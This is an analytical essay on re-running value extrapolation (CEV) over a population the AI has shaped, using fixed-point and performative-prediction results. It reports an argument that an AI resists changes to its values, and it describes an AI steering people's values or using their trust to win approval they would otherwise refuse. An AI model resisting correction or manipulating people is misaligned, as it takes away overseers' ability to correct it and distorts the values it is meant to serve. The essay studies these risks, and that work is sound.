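# Re-running value extrapolation on a changing population: convergence, oscillation and drift

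## What it means to re-run a value extrapolation, and why anyone would

Value extrapolation is a proposal for what a very powerful AI system should aim at. The AI would work out what people would value if they knew more, thought better and had reflected further, and then serve those values rather than simply carry out what people say they want. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people actually want. Its best-known form dates from 2004, and nobody has yet built a system that does it.

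A run is one complete extrapolation followed by the AI acting on the result. Its base population is the actual people whose values go into it, and its target is the set of values that comes out, which the AI then serves. A re-run is any later run, using the people alive at that time. By then the AI has been acting for years and may have cured diseases, reorganised the economy and taught a generation of children, so it has partly shaped the people whose values it now takes as input. Over repeated runs, the target might converge, oscillate between opposed positions or drift, and a designer needs some idea of which to expect before starting the first run.

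### From one man's mistake to humanity's wishes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) introduces extrapolation with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's usage, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who knows where it is and gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

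The step from decision to volition is so small here that people usually take it without noticing. It is much larger if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and the question is what the code of a safe superintelligence should look like. He would need years of education, including answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and different possible futures of the same Fred would end up writing different code. Some procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a dynamic, has to take a description of Fred's mind, add what he lacks and produce an answer. He adds that calling a procedure "extrapolation" does not guarantee anything about it, since someone could use the same word for imagining Fred replaced by a potted plant and decoding the waving of its leaves.

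Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everyone at once. It is what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be, and had matured further in one another's company. The AI acts on those wishes only where they converge and reinforce each other. People's own wishes also settle which of their desires should count and how to interpret the result. Because CEV considers the people we want to be, a person's volition can differ from their decisions. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. In fact, Fred simply hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred. The murder is therefore not part of Fred's volition, even though he has decided to commit it.

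Coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity can lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a reference site about alignment, illustrates the intended scope with two examples. Nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, however much they learned, so the AI should prevent that. It should not interfere with people's choice of pizza toppings, because they would go on disagreeing about those.

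Three measures describe how far an extrapolation should be trusted. Yudkowsky thought them makeshift and expected to replace them, but they are still useful for thinking about repeated runs.

- Spread is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute today, your volition about the banana has spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. If you would refuse the banana on getting it and complain about its absence on not getting it, your volition is muddled.
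- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At short distance you would agree on hearing the explanation. At medium distance you would need long education and argument first. At long distance you would find the wish incomprehensible.

A distant extrapolation can serve as a warning more readily than as an instruction. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow. Yudkowsky considers this a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess.

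### Iterating inside a run and re-running on people

"Doing it again" can mean two different things, and the literature on CEV does not always keep them apart.

One of them is inner iteration. If people want wisdom to count in the extrapolation, someone must define it, and asking which definition a wiser person would choose already relies on the word. Yudkowsky's example is that you cannot ask what definition of the invented word "flongy" you would pick if you were flongier. You can, however, start from terms that don't presuppose the answer, by asking what a person would mean by wisdom if they knew more and thought faster. You then extrapolate the person to be wiser in that sense, ask the wiser version the same question, and repeat until the answer stops changing, keeping track of the distance as it accumulates.

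All of this happens in the computer and does not affect the real Fred. The starting point is the same at the hundredth step as at the first, so a programmer who finds a fault in the procedure can discard everything and start again from the same Fred.

Re-running cannot be restarted in this way. Suppose the first target leads the AI to give every child a private tutor. Twenty years later the children are adults in the base population, and what the tutors taught them enters the next run. The people of the first run have aged, changed or died, and only records of their earlier values remain. Unlike inner iteration, re-running therefore forms a loop through the world: people's values determine the target, the AI acts on the target, and the people it has affected supply the input of the next run.

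A designer who confuses inner iteration with re-running the extrapolation will be falsely reassured when the calculation settles. Inner iteration may reach a stable answer in 2040 and another in 2060 that has little in common with the first.

### Three designs

Yudkowsky's own design is a single run whose main purpose is to choose its replacement, which is why he calls CEV an "initial dynamic". The programmers only need a method good enough to work out what method or other code humanity would want to run instead. The answer could be a better extrapolation procedure, a constitution or a legislature, and he calls this rewriting "renormalization". He withdrew his first rules about how much agreement an action needs two days after working them out, because a rule demanding compromise would have made the programmers' first draft too hard to replace. For the same reason, the initial method pools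 everyone's volitions instead of granting each person a separate wish. Humanity could vote through a collective procedure to switch to individual ones, but individual procedures provide no way to rewrite the arrangement that connects them.

The base population in this design is everyone alive when the run starts. Arbital argues against building in animals or the dead because that choice would be permanent, and the extrapolated living can decide to include them if that is right. It adds that the living are a simple group that includes everyone with a part in current politics. Small children and uncontacted tribes count too, partly because they will live in the resulting future. Arbital leaves the question of adding chimpanzees to the next renormalization. One commenter on the page replies that people could just as plausibly argue for everyone who has ever lived, or for future generations,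 and that none of these groups stands out enough to settle the argument.

The 2004 text is vague about timing, which determines whether this design contains a loop. If the method rewrites itself ten times before the AI acts on the world, those rounds are inner iteration, whereas a successor that acts for thirty years and then consults people afresh is re-running the extrapolation. Yudkowsky seems to have expected at least some re-runs. He writes that CEV may change as people mature and make more decisions, and he foresees a gradual handover to direct voting once people are wise enough for their votes to match their volitions.

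The second design schedules the re-runs, say one every ten years. The base population for each run is everyone alive on that date. The method stays the same unless the designers let a run amend it, but a re-run can still give new answers to old questions. Developers of language models commonly do something roughly similar when they train a model on people's comparisons between its answers, a technique known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026), traditional versions assume one pass over a fixed set of preferences, so any update means repeating the whole procedure, even though ideas of desirable behaviour keep changing in the meantime. These systems learn from stated preferences and extrapolate very little, but like a system with scheduled re-runs, they act for long periods on information about people's values that may be out of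 date.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, regards that stretch between updates as the central fault of the practice, which he calls "periodic re-closure". The system optimises for a fixed picture of human values until the next update, which "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". This is a fair description, but snapshots have the advantage that supervisors can compare two dated targets before the AI acts on the newer one.

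In the third design there are no dates. The AI keeps adjusting its picture of what people value as they live their lives. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a growing body of work in this direction, on the ground that alignment cannot remain a one-off objective once systems interact with people repeatedly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give the idea a simple mathematical form. Each simulated user has an assistant with a model M of the user's values V. At every step the model moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user:

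M(next) = (1 − λ)M + λV

At the same time, the assistant's influence draws the user a fraction α of the way towards the model. Both fractions are 0.1 by default. Without other influences, the gap between user and model shrinks by a fifth at each step until they meet halfway between their starting points. The assistant's model of the user becomes perfectly accurate, but half of the original gap closed because the user moved.

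The base population here is whoever is using the system at the moment, with values inferred one person at a time, and the updating rule itself is fixed. Spizzirri is therefore no more satisfied with continuous updating than with periodic updating, since the numbers change but the form of what the system optimises does not. He wants a system whose concepts of value can themselves change through its dealings with people, though he concedes that nobody knows whether this is achievable. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) instead argue that if an AI is going to shape preferences anyway, we should design how it does so, aiming for changes that people endorse on reflection and that resist manipulation.

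These designs reflect different expectations about where the process ends. Yudkowsky's might hand over to a permanent arrangement after one or two rounds. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which treats CEV as a historical forerunner, does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to any coherent endpoint. If there is no such endpoint, re-runs do not lead towards a final answer, and a scheme of repeated runs needs rules that can work indefinitely.

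### Why one run may not be enough

An ideal extrapolation would never need repeating, because it would already include what people would want in every later circumstance, even those they could not have imagined. The case for re-running therefore depends on the specific ways a real run falls short.

Some of the missing information does not exist yet, because parts of the future depend on decisions that humanity has not made. Where the extrapolation shows wide spread for this reason, Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep the options open and wait. Waiting only makes sense if the AI re-runs the extrapolation afterwards. Spread thus also shows which questions a re-run could give a new result on.

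A commenter in *mahatma armstrong ceved to death*, a discussion thread on the web forum LessWrong, observes that many values come from experience and that there is a limit to how far anyone can extrapolate from experiences they have not had. Business plans are of limited use for a similar reason, since firms discover opportunities by doing business. A good enough simulation would supply the missing experience, but *coherent extrapolated dreaming*, an essay on the same forum, shows how its builders' mistakes could affect the result. If researchers take astrology for established fact, they will adjust their simulated world until the planets govern people's lives in it. A person who lives there for ages, growing ever wiser, will come out believing in astrology. A later run on people who have lived in the real world might expose the fault, provided that the researchers do not put these people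 through the same simulator.

Another reason to re-run the extrapolation is that the population changes. A century after the first run, almost nobody whose values went into it would still be alive, unless the AI had slowed ageing, which Yudkowsky gives as an example of a background rule he would like to see changed. Arbital's reason for choosing people alive today is that they have a part in current politics, and the same reason would apply to people alive in 2100. If the target is computed only once, the later generation's values count only as far as its predecessors would have allowed for them.

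Spizzirri gives the most developed version of another reason to re-run an extrapolation. He argues that any fixed statement of values will fit badly in situations that the AI itself brings about. In one of his examples, designers tell a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system then becomes able to produce clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer. An explanation can now be clear without being faithful, and the original instruction does not specify which quality the designers wanted, since nobody had needed to tell them apart. The meaning of consent becomes unclear in the same way. It used to mean explicit approval, but an assistant that has won a user's deep trust can obtain explicit approval for things that the user would have refused without the relationship.

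Spizzirri mainly criticizes present training methods, and a defender of CEV could object that extrapolation is a procedure, not a fixed list of values. He anticipates a version of this objection when he says that rational reflection in a world without AI may give different results from the same reflection in a world that AI has transformed. That seems right, and it supports re-running the extrapolation. But the consent example also counts against re-running it carelessly, because if trust in the assistant has distorted what people approve of, a new run will take the distorted approval as its input.

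None of these reasons helps if the system will not accept updates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that technology, social development and growth have repeatedly changed human values and will almost certainly do so again, so an AI needs a revisable picture of human welfare. It also argues that an AI will not have one by default, because a system that pursues its present values has reason to resist any change that would make it pursue them less. Designers who want to re-run the extrapolation therefore have to provide for that in the first run.

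### How quickly a forecast goes stale

The most general reason to re-run is that prediction fails with time, and simple arithmetic shows how stubborn the failure can be. Suppose that an AI forecasts what a population will come to value, starting with an error of 1%, and that the error doubles every five years. Growing from 1% to 100% means growing a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or 33 years. After that the forecast is worthless. Now suppose that the designers achieve a tenfold improvement and start from an error of 0.1%. The forecast lasts for 50 years. All that extra precision has bought about 17 years, and the next tenfold improvement buys the same 17 years again. In general, if D is the doubling time, e the starting error and E the largest error one can tolerate, the forecast stays usable for

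D × log₂(E / e)

years. The starting error sits inside a logarithm, which is why improving it helps so little.

Re-running the extrapolation works much better than relying on a single forecast. If each new reading of the population brings the error back down to 1%, then a re-run every ten years keeps it below 4%, and one every twenty years keeps it below 16%. A single forecast would need an initial error of about one part in 26 million to stay within 4% for a century.

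The five-year doubling time is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure for human values. Errors do grow exponentially in many systems where small causes have large effects, such as the weather, and Yudkowsky describes life as chaotic in this way. An AI's forecasts are also limited because the future will include the AI's own discoveries, which it cannot account for before making them.

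The 1% reading may also be optimistic. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session contained 60 such choices, six of which were repeated in every session. With no AI trying to influence them, participants changed their answer to the same case 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Some seemed to have simplified their way of deciding, while others simply varied, perhaps because they were tired or inattentive. Averaging over a large population removes much of the random variation, but it doesn't remove shifts that many people share or show whether a shift came from a change of mind or a lapse of attention. A re-run that treats every difference from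 the last reading as moral progress will therefore mistake some noise for progress.

Two objections limit the argument from prediction. The first is that populations are easier to forecast than individuals. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that cannot foresee any individual's view but is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people, fully extrapolated, would agree on some point, and he thinks this might be enough for emergency help to humanity. The error in such an aggregate may grow slowly or level off well short of 100%. The second objection is that extrapolation is not forecasting, since we can work out that Fred would choose box B without predicting the next thirty years of his life.

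The second objection holds for some parts of CEV but not others. Adding a known fact to a mind involves little forecasting. Working out what people would want after growing up further together means following an imagined society through years of argument and changing fashion, so the doubling errors return. The need for re-runs therefore depends on which parts of the definition most affect the result. A target based mostly on better information could stay valid for a long time, while one based on decades of simulated moral growth may be out of date before the AI has finished acting on it.

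### The difficulty left open in 2004

CEV is also meant to check whether what people do now threatens things they will later value, and to act on that early. In Yudkowsky's words, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." But the AI's actions would be among the strongest influences on those later people. Computing the AI's target therefore requires knowing what people will come to regret, which depends on what the AI does, which depends on the target. Yudkowsky called this an order-of-evaluation problem and wrote that he was still thinking about how to keep it from becoming an infinite recursion.

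The same problem arises in Arbital's discussion of asking an AI what civilisation will think in a thousand years, because the AI would itself affect the answer. Assuming that the AI does nothing does not help, since people left alone might by then have damaged their own minds through careless modification. Instead of forecasting actual opinion, Arbital proposes specifying which kinds of change count as improvement: learning new facts, hearing more arguments and understanding oneself better. This gives the calculation a direction, but the AI still influences the input, because the facts people encounter and the arguments they find persuasive will depend on the world that the AI has made.

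Because of the recursion, a test of later approval may not settle which policy an AI should follow. Suppose the AI can follow policy A or policy B, and a policy passes if the people it produces approve of it. If life under each policy produces people who approve of it, both pass, and the test gives no basis for choosing between them. If A produces people who want B and B produces people who want A, neither passes.

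Re-running the extrapolation on real people avoids the infinite regress in practice, because each run takes the population as it is at the time and does not have to solve for all later runs at once. The process is still circular, but the circularity now unfolds over time in real people's lives, since each run starts with people whom the previous target helped to form.

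## Writing the loop as an equation and finding where it settles

Two short equations can describe a loop in which people's values set the target and the target then changes people's values. The equations leave out most of what makes values interesting, but they show which quantities determine whether repeated runs settle, oscillate or drift. A designer can try to measure those quantities.

### From two rules to one number

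Let x be a number that describes where people stand on one question, such as the percentage of today's resources they think should go towards the welfare of future generations. A run takes x as its input and produces a target, v, on the same scale. The simplest link between the two is a straight line:

v = a + s·x

Here a is the part of the target that does not depend on present opinion. It is what the extrapolation adds for everyone, such as facts about the climate or arguments that almost anybody would accept once they heard them. The responsiveness, s, is how far the target moves when people's actual values move by one unit. If s is 0, the extrapolation gives the same answer whatever people now think, as it might on a question that facts alone can settle. If s is 1, the target moves exactly as much as opinion does. If s is above 1, the extrapolation exaggerates differences between populations.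 If s is below 0, the target moves the opposite way from opinion, for example because the AI is compensating for something people have come to neglect.

The AI acts on the target, and by the next run people have moved part of the way towards it:

next x = (1 − m)·x + m·v

The influence share, m, is the fraction of the gap between people's values and the target that closes between two runs. It is 0 if the AI leaves people's values unchanged and 1 if they adopt the target completely. An m of 0.5 could mean that everyone moves halfway, or that half of the people move all the way and the rest do not move. The average is the same in both cases, so an equation for the average does not show that the second population is divided.

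Substituting the first rule into the second gives

next x = (1 − m + m·s)·x + m·a

A fixed point is a value of x that the loop returns unchanged. If we set next x equal to x, m cancels out and we get

fixed point = a / (1 − s)

At this point the target and people's values coincide. To see what happens elsewhere, write x as the fixed point plus a deviation. The constant terms cancel, and each run multiplies the deviation by the loop factor:

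k = 1 − m(1 − s)

Suppose a = 16, s = 0.2 and m = 0.5, so the fixed point is 16/0.8 = 20. If people start at 30, the first target is 22 and they move halfway, to 26. The second target is 21.2, which brings them to 23.6. Their deviation from 20 falls from 10 to 6 to 3.6, multiplied by 0.6 each time.

The influence share, m, does not appear in the formula for the fixed point. If the AI's influence were a tenth as strong, with m = 0.05, k would be 0.96 and the deviation would take 17 runs to halve, but the population would still move toward 20. Weak influence therefore slows the shift away from a population's original values without preventing it, which gives people more time to notice where they are heading.

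### Five loops side by side

The table follows a deviation of 1 through ten runs for five values of s, with m = 0.5 throughout.

| s | k | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 5 | Run 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.01 | Settles |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No pull back, so drift |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.61 | 2.59 | Runs away |
| −2.6 | −0.8 | −0.80 | 0.64 | −0.51 | −0.33 | 0.11 | Shrinking swings |
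| −3.4 | −1.2 | −1.20 | 1.44 | −1.73 | −2.49 | 6.19 | Growing swings |

When s is exactly 1, the formula for the fixed point divides by zero. If a is also 0, every position is a fixed point, and the loop stays wherever a disturbance leaves it. The simulated users of Tomašev and colleagues, who met their assistants halfway between the two starting positions, are in a similar situation. If a is not 0, the target stays the same distance ahead of people, and they follow it indefinitely, moving by m·a per run. The deviation in this row is best read as the difference between a population that received a nudge and an identical one that did not. That difference never fades, so random disturbances can accumulate.

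The deviation in the runaway loop grows slowly at first, taking more than seven runs to double. In each of the first three runs it changes by 10–12% of its original size, which a designer could easily mistake for noise. On a scale with ends, such as a percentage, the value keeps moving away until it reaches one of them.

In the two swinging loops, the target moves much further than people do. With s = −2.6, people 1 unit above the fixed point produce a target 2.6 units below it, and moving halfway to that target leaves them 0.8 units below the fixed point. An observer who compared successive targets might be alarmed by a loop that is settling.

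The loop settles if k lies between −1 and 1, which requires s to be between 1 − 2/m and 1. Only the lower limit depends on m. It is −1 if people move all the way to each target, −3 if they move halfway and −19 if they move a tenth of the way. Reducing the AI's influence can therefore turn growing swings into shrinking ones, but it cannot stop a loop with s above 1 from diverging.

With several values that affect one another, x becomes a list of numbers and s becomes a matrix, a table of how much each part of the target responds to each value. Testing the values one at a time can then be misleading. Suppose one more unit of concern for liberty raises the target for equality by two units, while one more unit of concern for equality lowers the target for liberty by two. At m = 0.5, each value would settle quickly alone, with k = 0.5, because neither affects its own target. Together, they make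 the population spiral outward, and its distance from the fixed point grows by about 12% with each run.

### When a fixed point has to exist

An extrapolation is unlikely to be a straight line over the whole range of possible values. In general, v can be any function of x. The fixed points are the values of x where v equals x, and the slope of the function at each fixed point replaces s.

Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees at least one such place if the possible values form a bounded region that includes its edges and has no holes or dents, and the rule maps this region into itself without jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, show the one-dimensional case with a pencil. In a square with x along the bottom and v up the side, the diagonal marks where the two are equal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without leaving the square or lifting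 the pencil must touch the diagonal. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used this argument to answer the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who had held that public economic forecasts could not be accurate because people react to them. If the reaction is continuous, some forecast will come true after it is published.

Brouwer's theorem does not determine how many fixed points there are or whether the loop will reach any of them. For example, an extrapolation might simulate people discussing a question in random groups of three, with each group adopting its majority view. If a share x of people hold a view beforehand, 3x² − 2x³ hold it afterward. This rule has fixed points at 0%, 50% and 100%. At 50% the slope is 1.5, so with m = 0.5 the loop factor is 1.25 and deviations grow. At 0% and 100% the slope is 0 and deviations halve with each run. If 45% of people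 hold the view at the start, 14% hold it after ten runs, but if 55% hold it at the start, 86% do. The two populations are in different basins of attraction, where a basin is the set of starting values from which the loop settles at a particular fixed point. Small differences in the first base population can therefore decide the final outcome, even though every run follows the same smooth rule.

Banach's contraction theorem gives a stronger guarantee under a stricter condition. If every run multiplies the distance between any two possible populations by at most some fixed factor below 1, there is exactly one fixed point, and the loop approaches it from every starting position. In the straight-line model, this condition means that k must lie between −1 and 1.

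The theorem also limits how far people's values still have to move before they settle. If the last run changed their values by c, the remaining distance is at most c·k/(1 − k), ignoring the sign of k. After a change of 2 points, the limit is 3 points if k is 0.6 but 38 points if k is 0.95. A small change between two runs is therefore poor evidence that the loop has nearly settled without a good estimate of k.

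An abrupt rule can leave the loop with no fixed point. Suppose the AI fully supports a minority language if no more than half of the population values it, and drops it completely otherwise. The target jumps from 100 to 0 without crossing the diagonal. With m = 0.5, the share of people who value the language ends up alternating between about 33% and 67%. With m = 0.1, it alternates between about 47% and 53%, but the target still jumps between 0 and 100, so the schools and broadcasters that depend on the AI's support repeatedly gain and lose all of it. A choice between policies A and B also has no fixed point if each policy produces people who want the other.

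### The closest proved result

The closest thing to a proved theory of re-run extrapolation concerns predictive models that are refitted to data about people they have already influenced. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges applicants a higher interest rate if its model rates them as risky, which makes them more likely to default. The bank later refits the model to data that its own decisions helped to produce. Predictions are "performative" if they change what they predict, and a model is "performatively stable" if refitting it to the data that results from using it gives the same model.

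The model corresponds to the target and the data to people's values. Refitting means choosing the model with the lowest average loss, a measure of its error, on the latest data. Whether repeated refitting settles depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the earth mover's distance: if we picture a distribution as a pile of earth, this is the least work needed to reshape one pile into another.
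- The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit.
- The curvature, γ, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends upwards as the model moves away from its best setting.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and refitting approaches it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ, because the data move by at most ε when the model moves by one unit, and the best model then moves by at most β/γ for each unit the data move. Since εβ/γ is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem applies.

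With β = 2, γ = 1 and ε = 0.3, the condition holds because 0.3 is less than 0.5, and the factor is 0.6 per round. Ten rounds reduce any initial distance to less than 1% of its size. If people reacted twice as strongly, with ε = 0.6, the factor would be 1.2 and convergence would no longer be guaranteed.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that each condition is needed. In one counterexample, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts more than ½ and 1 if it predicts less. No model is stable, and refitting alternates between 1 and 0 forever. In another, the loss has no curvature and the model is set on a scale from −1 to 1. The only stable setting is 0, but if the data lean even slightly to one side, the best response is the opposite extreme, so refitting alternates between 1 and −1 however weakly people react. An extrapolation that simply maximised one quantity would have the same weakness, because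 a tiny shift in opinion could send its target from one end of the scale to the other. Refitting can also fail if the loss has curvature but is not smooth, or if both properties hold but ε is greater than γ/β.

It is easier to guarantee that a stable model exists than that refitting will converge to one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists for any finite ε if the range of models is bounded and the loss is continuous and convex, meaning it never bends downwards. Strong reactions may prevent refitting from reaching a stable model, but they do not by themselves rule one out.

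### Populations that remember earlier targets

The original theory assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first. This is unrealistic for values, since people who grew up under one target bring its effects to the next run. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data. In one of its examples, a fraction δ of the population reflects the latest model and the rest carries over from the previous round. For averages, this is the partial-adjustment rule above, with δ in place of m.

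The condition for convergence becomes ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now limits the effect of both the model and past data. With β = 2, γ = 1 and ε = 0.3, the new factor is 0.9. The loop still settles, but the guaranteed time to come within 1% rises from 10 rounds to 44.

Brown and colleagues give an example in which the older condition can hold even though the process never settles. The next outcome is 1 + εy + εθ, where y is the present outcome and θ is the model, and each refit sets θ equal to the latest outcome. Since β and γ are equal, the older condition requires only that ε be below 1. But each change is 2ε times the previous one, so with ε = 0.6 the changes grow by 20% per round.

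The stricter condition can also fail for a loop that settles. In the straight-line model, people's previous values have weight 1 − m and the target has weight m, so ε must be at least the larger of the two. If we take β/γ to be the size of s, a loop with m = 0.2 and s = 0.5 fails the condition, because 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Yet its loop factor is 0.9, so it settles. The theorem uses only the sizes of the effects, so its condition has to cover the worst way they could combine.

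Brown and colleagues also study a method in which the institution refits its model only after the population has stopped reacting to it. This too converges under suitable conditions, although it takes more rounds. For a value-serving AI, waiting longer to refit can be harmful if responsiveness is strongly negative. Holding a target for two intervals instead of one raises the influence share from 0.5 to 0.75. In the fourth row of the table, where s is −2.6, this changes k from −0.8 to −1.7, so the swings grow instead of shrinking.

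### What researchers learned in 2026

When εβ/γ is above 1, simple refitting may fail, and in the worst case more sophisticated methods probably won't find a stable point efficiently either. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show that once the ratio exceeds 1 by a fixed amount, finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-hard. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) in general-sum games, a problem with no known efficient general method. The result holds even if the loss is quadratic and people respond linearly.

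With one quantity, a/(1 − s) is quick to calculate. The difficulty comes from having many quantities at once, each with upper and lower limits that may or may not apply. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that any method that works by refitting may need a number of refits that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A fixed point for a whole system of human values might therefore exist without anyone, including the AI, being able to find it in a reasonable time. But these are worst cases, and nobody knows whether human values resemble them.

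Another approach is to relax the definition of stability. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) let an institution keep its successive models and pick one at random for each use. The mixture counts as stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. They prove that, for a wide range of losses, standard learning methods lead to such a mixture however people respond, even if their response jumps abruptly as the model changes.

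One of these methods fits each model to all past data instead of only the latest. In the counterexample that produced 1, 0, 1, 0, the data from earlier rounds damp the oscillation. Starting from 0, the fitted values become 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on, approaching ½. A value-serving AI could do something similar by giving earlier populations weight in every later run, although people's values would then count long after their deaths.

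Farina and Perdomo extend the result to populations with memory, but they use a weaker definition of "stable", which requires only that no single fixed model would have had a lower average loss over the whole history than the sequence of models actually used. The population may never stop changing. Applied to values, the guarantee could hold through centuries of drift, as long as the successive targets kept up.

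The number of rounds is another obstacle. A bank can refit a model every month, but a scheme that re-runs the extrapolation every decade gets few attempts. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give a method whose number of deployments grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the required precision. They also prove that, at high precision, no method can do much better in the worst case. For a target with 100 parameters, this suggests hundreds of runs, or thousands of years at one run per decade. In practice, the AI would have to do most of the searching on simulated people, and inaccuracies in the simulation would limit how accurate the answer could be.

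The same work links the two definitions of stability. If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the models in the kind of mixture that its method finds gives a single stable model. This holds even when εβ/γ is exactly 1, where ordinary refitting can alternate forever.

### Which assumptions values may break

The convergence results for a single model all require people to react smoothly and not too strongly. Farina and Perdomo say this restriction is plainly false in practice because institutions so often act on cut-offs. Public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and researchers found a jump in the actual chance of graduating at that threshold. Coherent extrapolated volition also contains an abrupt rule, since the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. The AI could start acting when agreement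 rises just above the required level, stop when its action pushes agreement back below that level, and then repeat the cycle.

The curvature condition may also fail. It requires one target to be clearly best and the alternatives to get steadily worse with distance from it. Where extrapolated wishes are muddled or evenly balanced, two very different targets may be almost equally good, and a slight change in the population could move the answer from one to the other.

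A further assumption is that the response rule stays the same. An AI that becomes better at teaching and persuading will have a larger m in later runs, and a run that rewrites the extrapolation method changes a and s. The loop factor k then varies between runs, and the initial deviation is multiplied by the product of its values. A run with k = 0.6 followed by two with k = 1.5 leaves a deviation 35% larger than it was at the start. Three reassuring runs in the 2040s would therefore be weak evidence about the 2080s if the AI had become much more capable in between.

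The mathematics also requires a measure of distance between populations, because without one it makes no sense to ask whether deviations shrink. That distance would be hard to define if one population had concepts that the other lacked. This can happen when a single value splits in two, as in Spizzirri's example of transparency, which splits into clarity and faithfulness once a system can be clear without being faithful.

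Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed response rule exists, let alone how sensitive it is. They recommend reading their guarantees as conditional claims that refitting is a sensible policy if the world does not react too strongly to the model or to its own history. A designer of repeated extrapolation is in a weaker position than a bank, which can at least choose its loss function and compare many rounds of data.

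### A loop can settle in a bad place

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which refitting converges to the worst possible model. The loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, where θ is the model and z is the data, and people respond so that z = εθ. With the earlier values of β = 2, γ = 1 and ε = 0.3, every condition for convergence holds, and refitting multiplies θ by 0.6 each round, so θ approaches 0. But a model's loss on the data it produces is −0.1θ², which is highest at 0, so each round makes the result worse. If θ can range from −10 to 10, the stable model has a loss of 0, while the models at the two ends have a loss of −10.

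Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable models lie close to the best ones if people react weakly and the loss does not change too quickly with the data. Their bound on the distance is useful in some problems, but Miller and colleagues point out that in this one it is as wide as the range of available models, so it excludes none of them.

Stability is also easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that testing a model for stability takes only the data it produces, while testing whether it is the best requires knowing how every alternative would perform on the data that alternative would have produced. For a value-serving AI, that would mean knowing how people would have turned out under every other target. Designers are therefore likely to check for stability, and they risk treating the result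 as evidence of quality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

They also distinguish two ways a model can come to fit its data. It can learn, which means fitting people as they are, or steer, which means moving people to where they are easier to fit. In the example with a fixed point of 20, people began at 30 and the first target was 22. By the time the loop settles, the target has moved down 2 points and people have moved down 10. The whole gap closed because people changed, since the target moved away from where they started.

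For values, aiming for the best model could be worse than aiming for a stable one, because "best" means having the lowest loss on the people the model has produced, and people who are easy to predict produce a low loss. The coin example of Perdomo and colleagues shows the effect on a small scale. Suppose that a coin lands heads 70% of the time if nobody makes a forecast, and that each percentage point a forecast is above or below 50% raises or lowers the chance of heads by 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 75%, and it is accurate. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Exaggerating the forecast lowers the error because it makes the coin more predictable.

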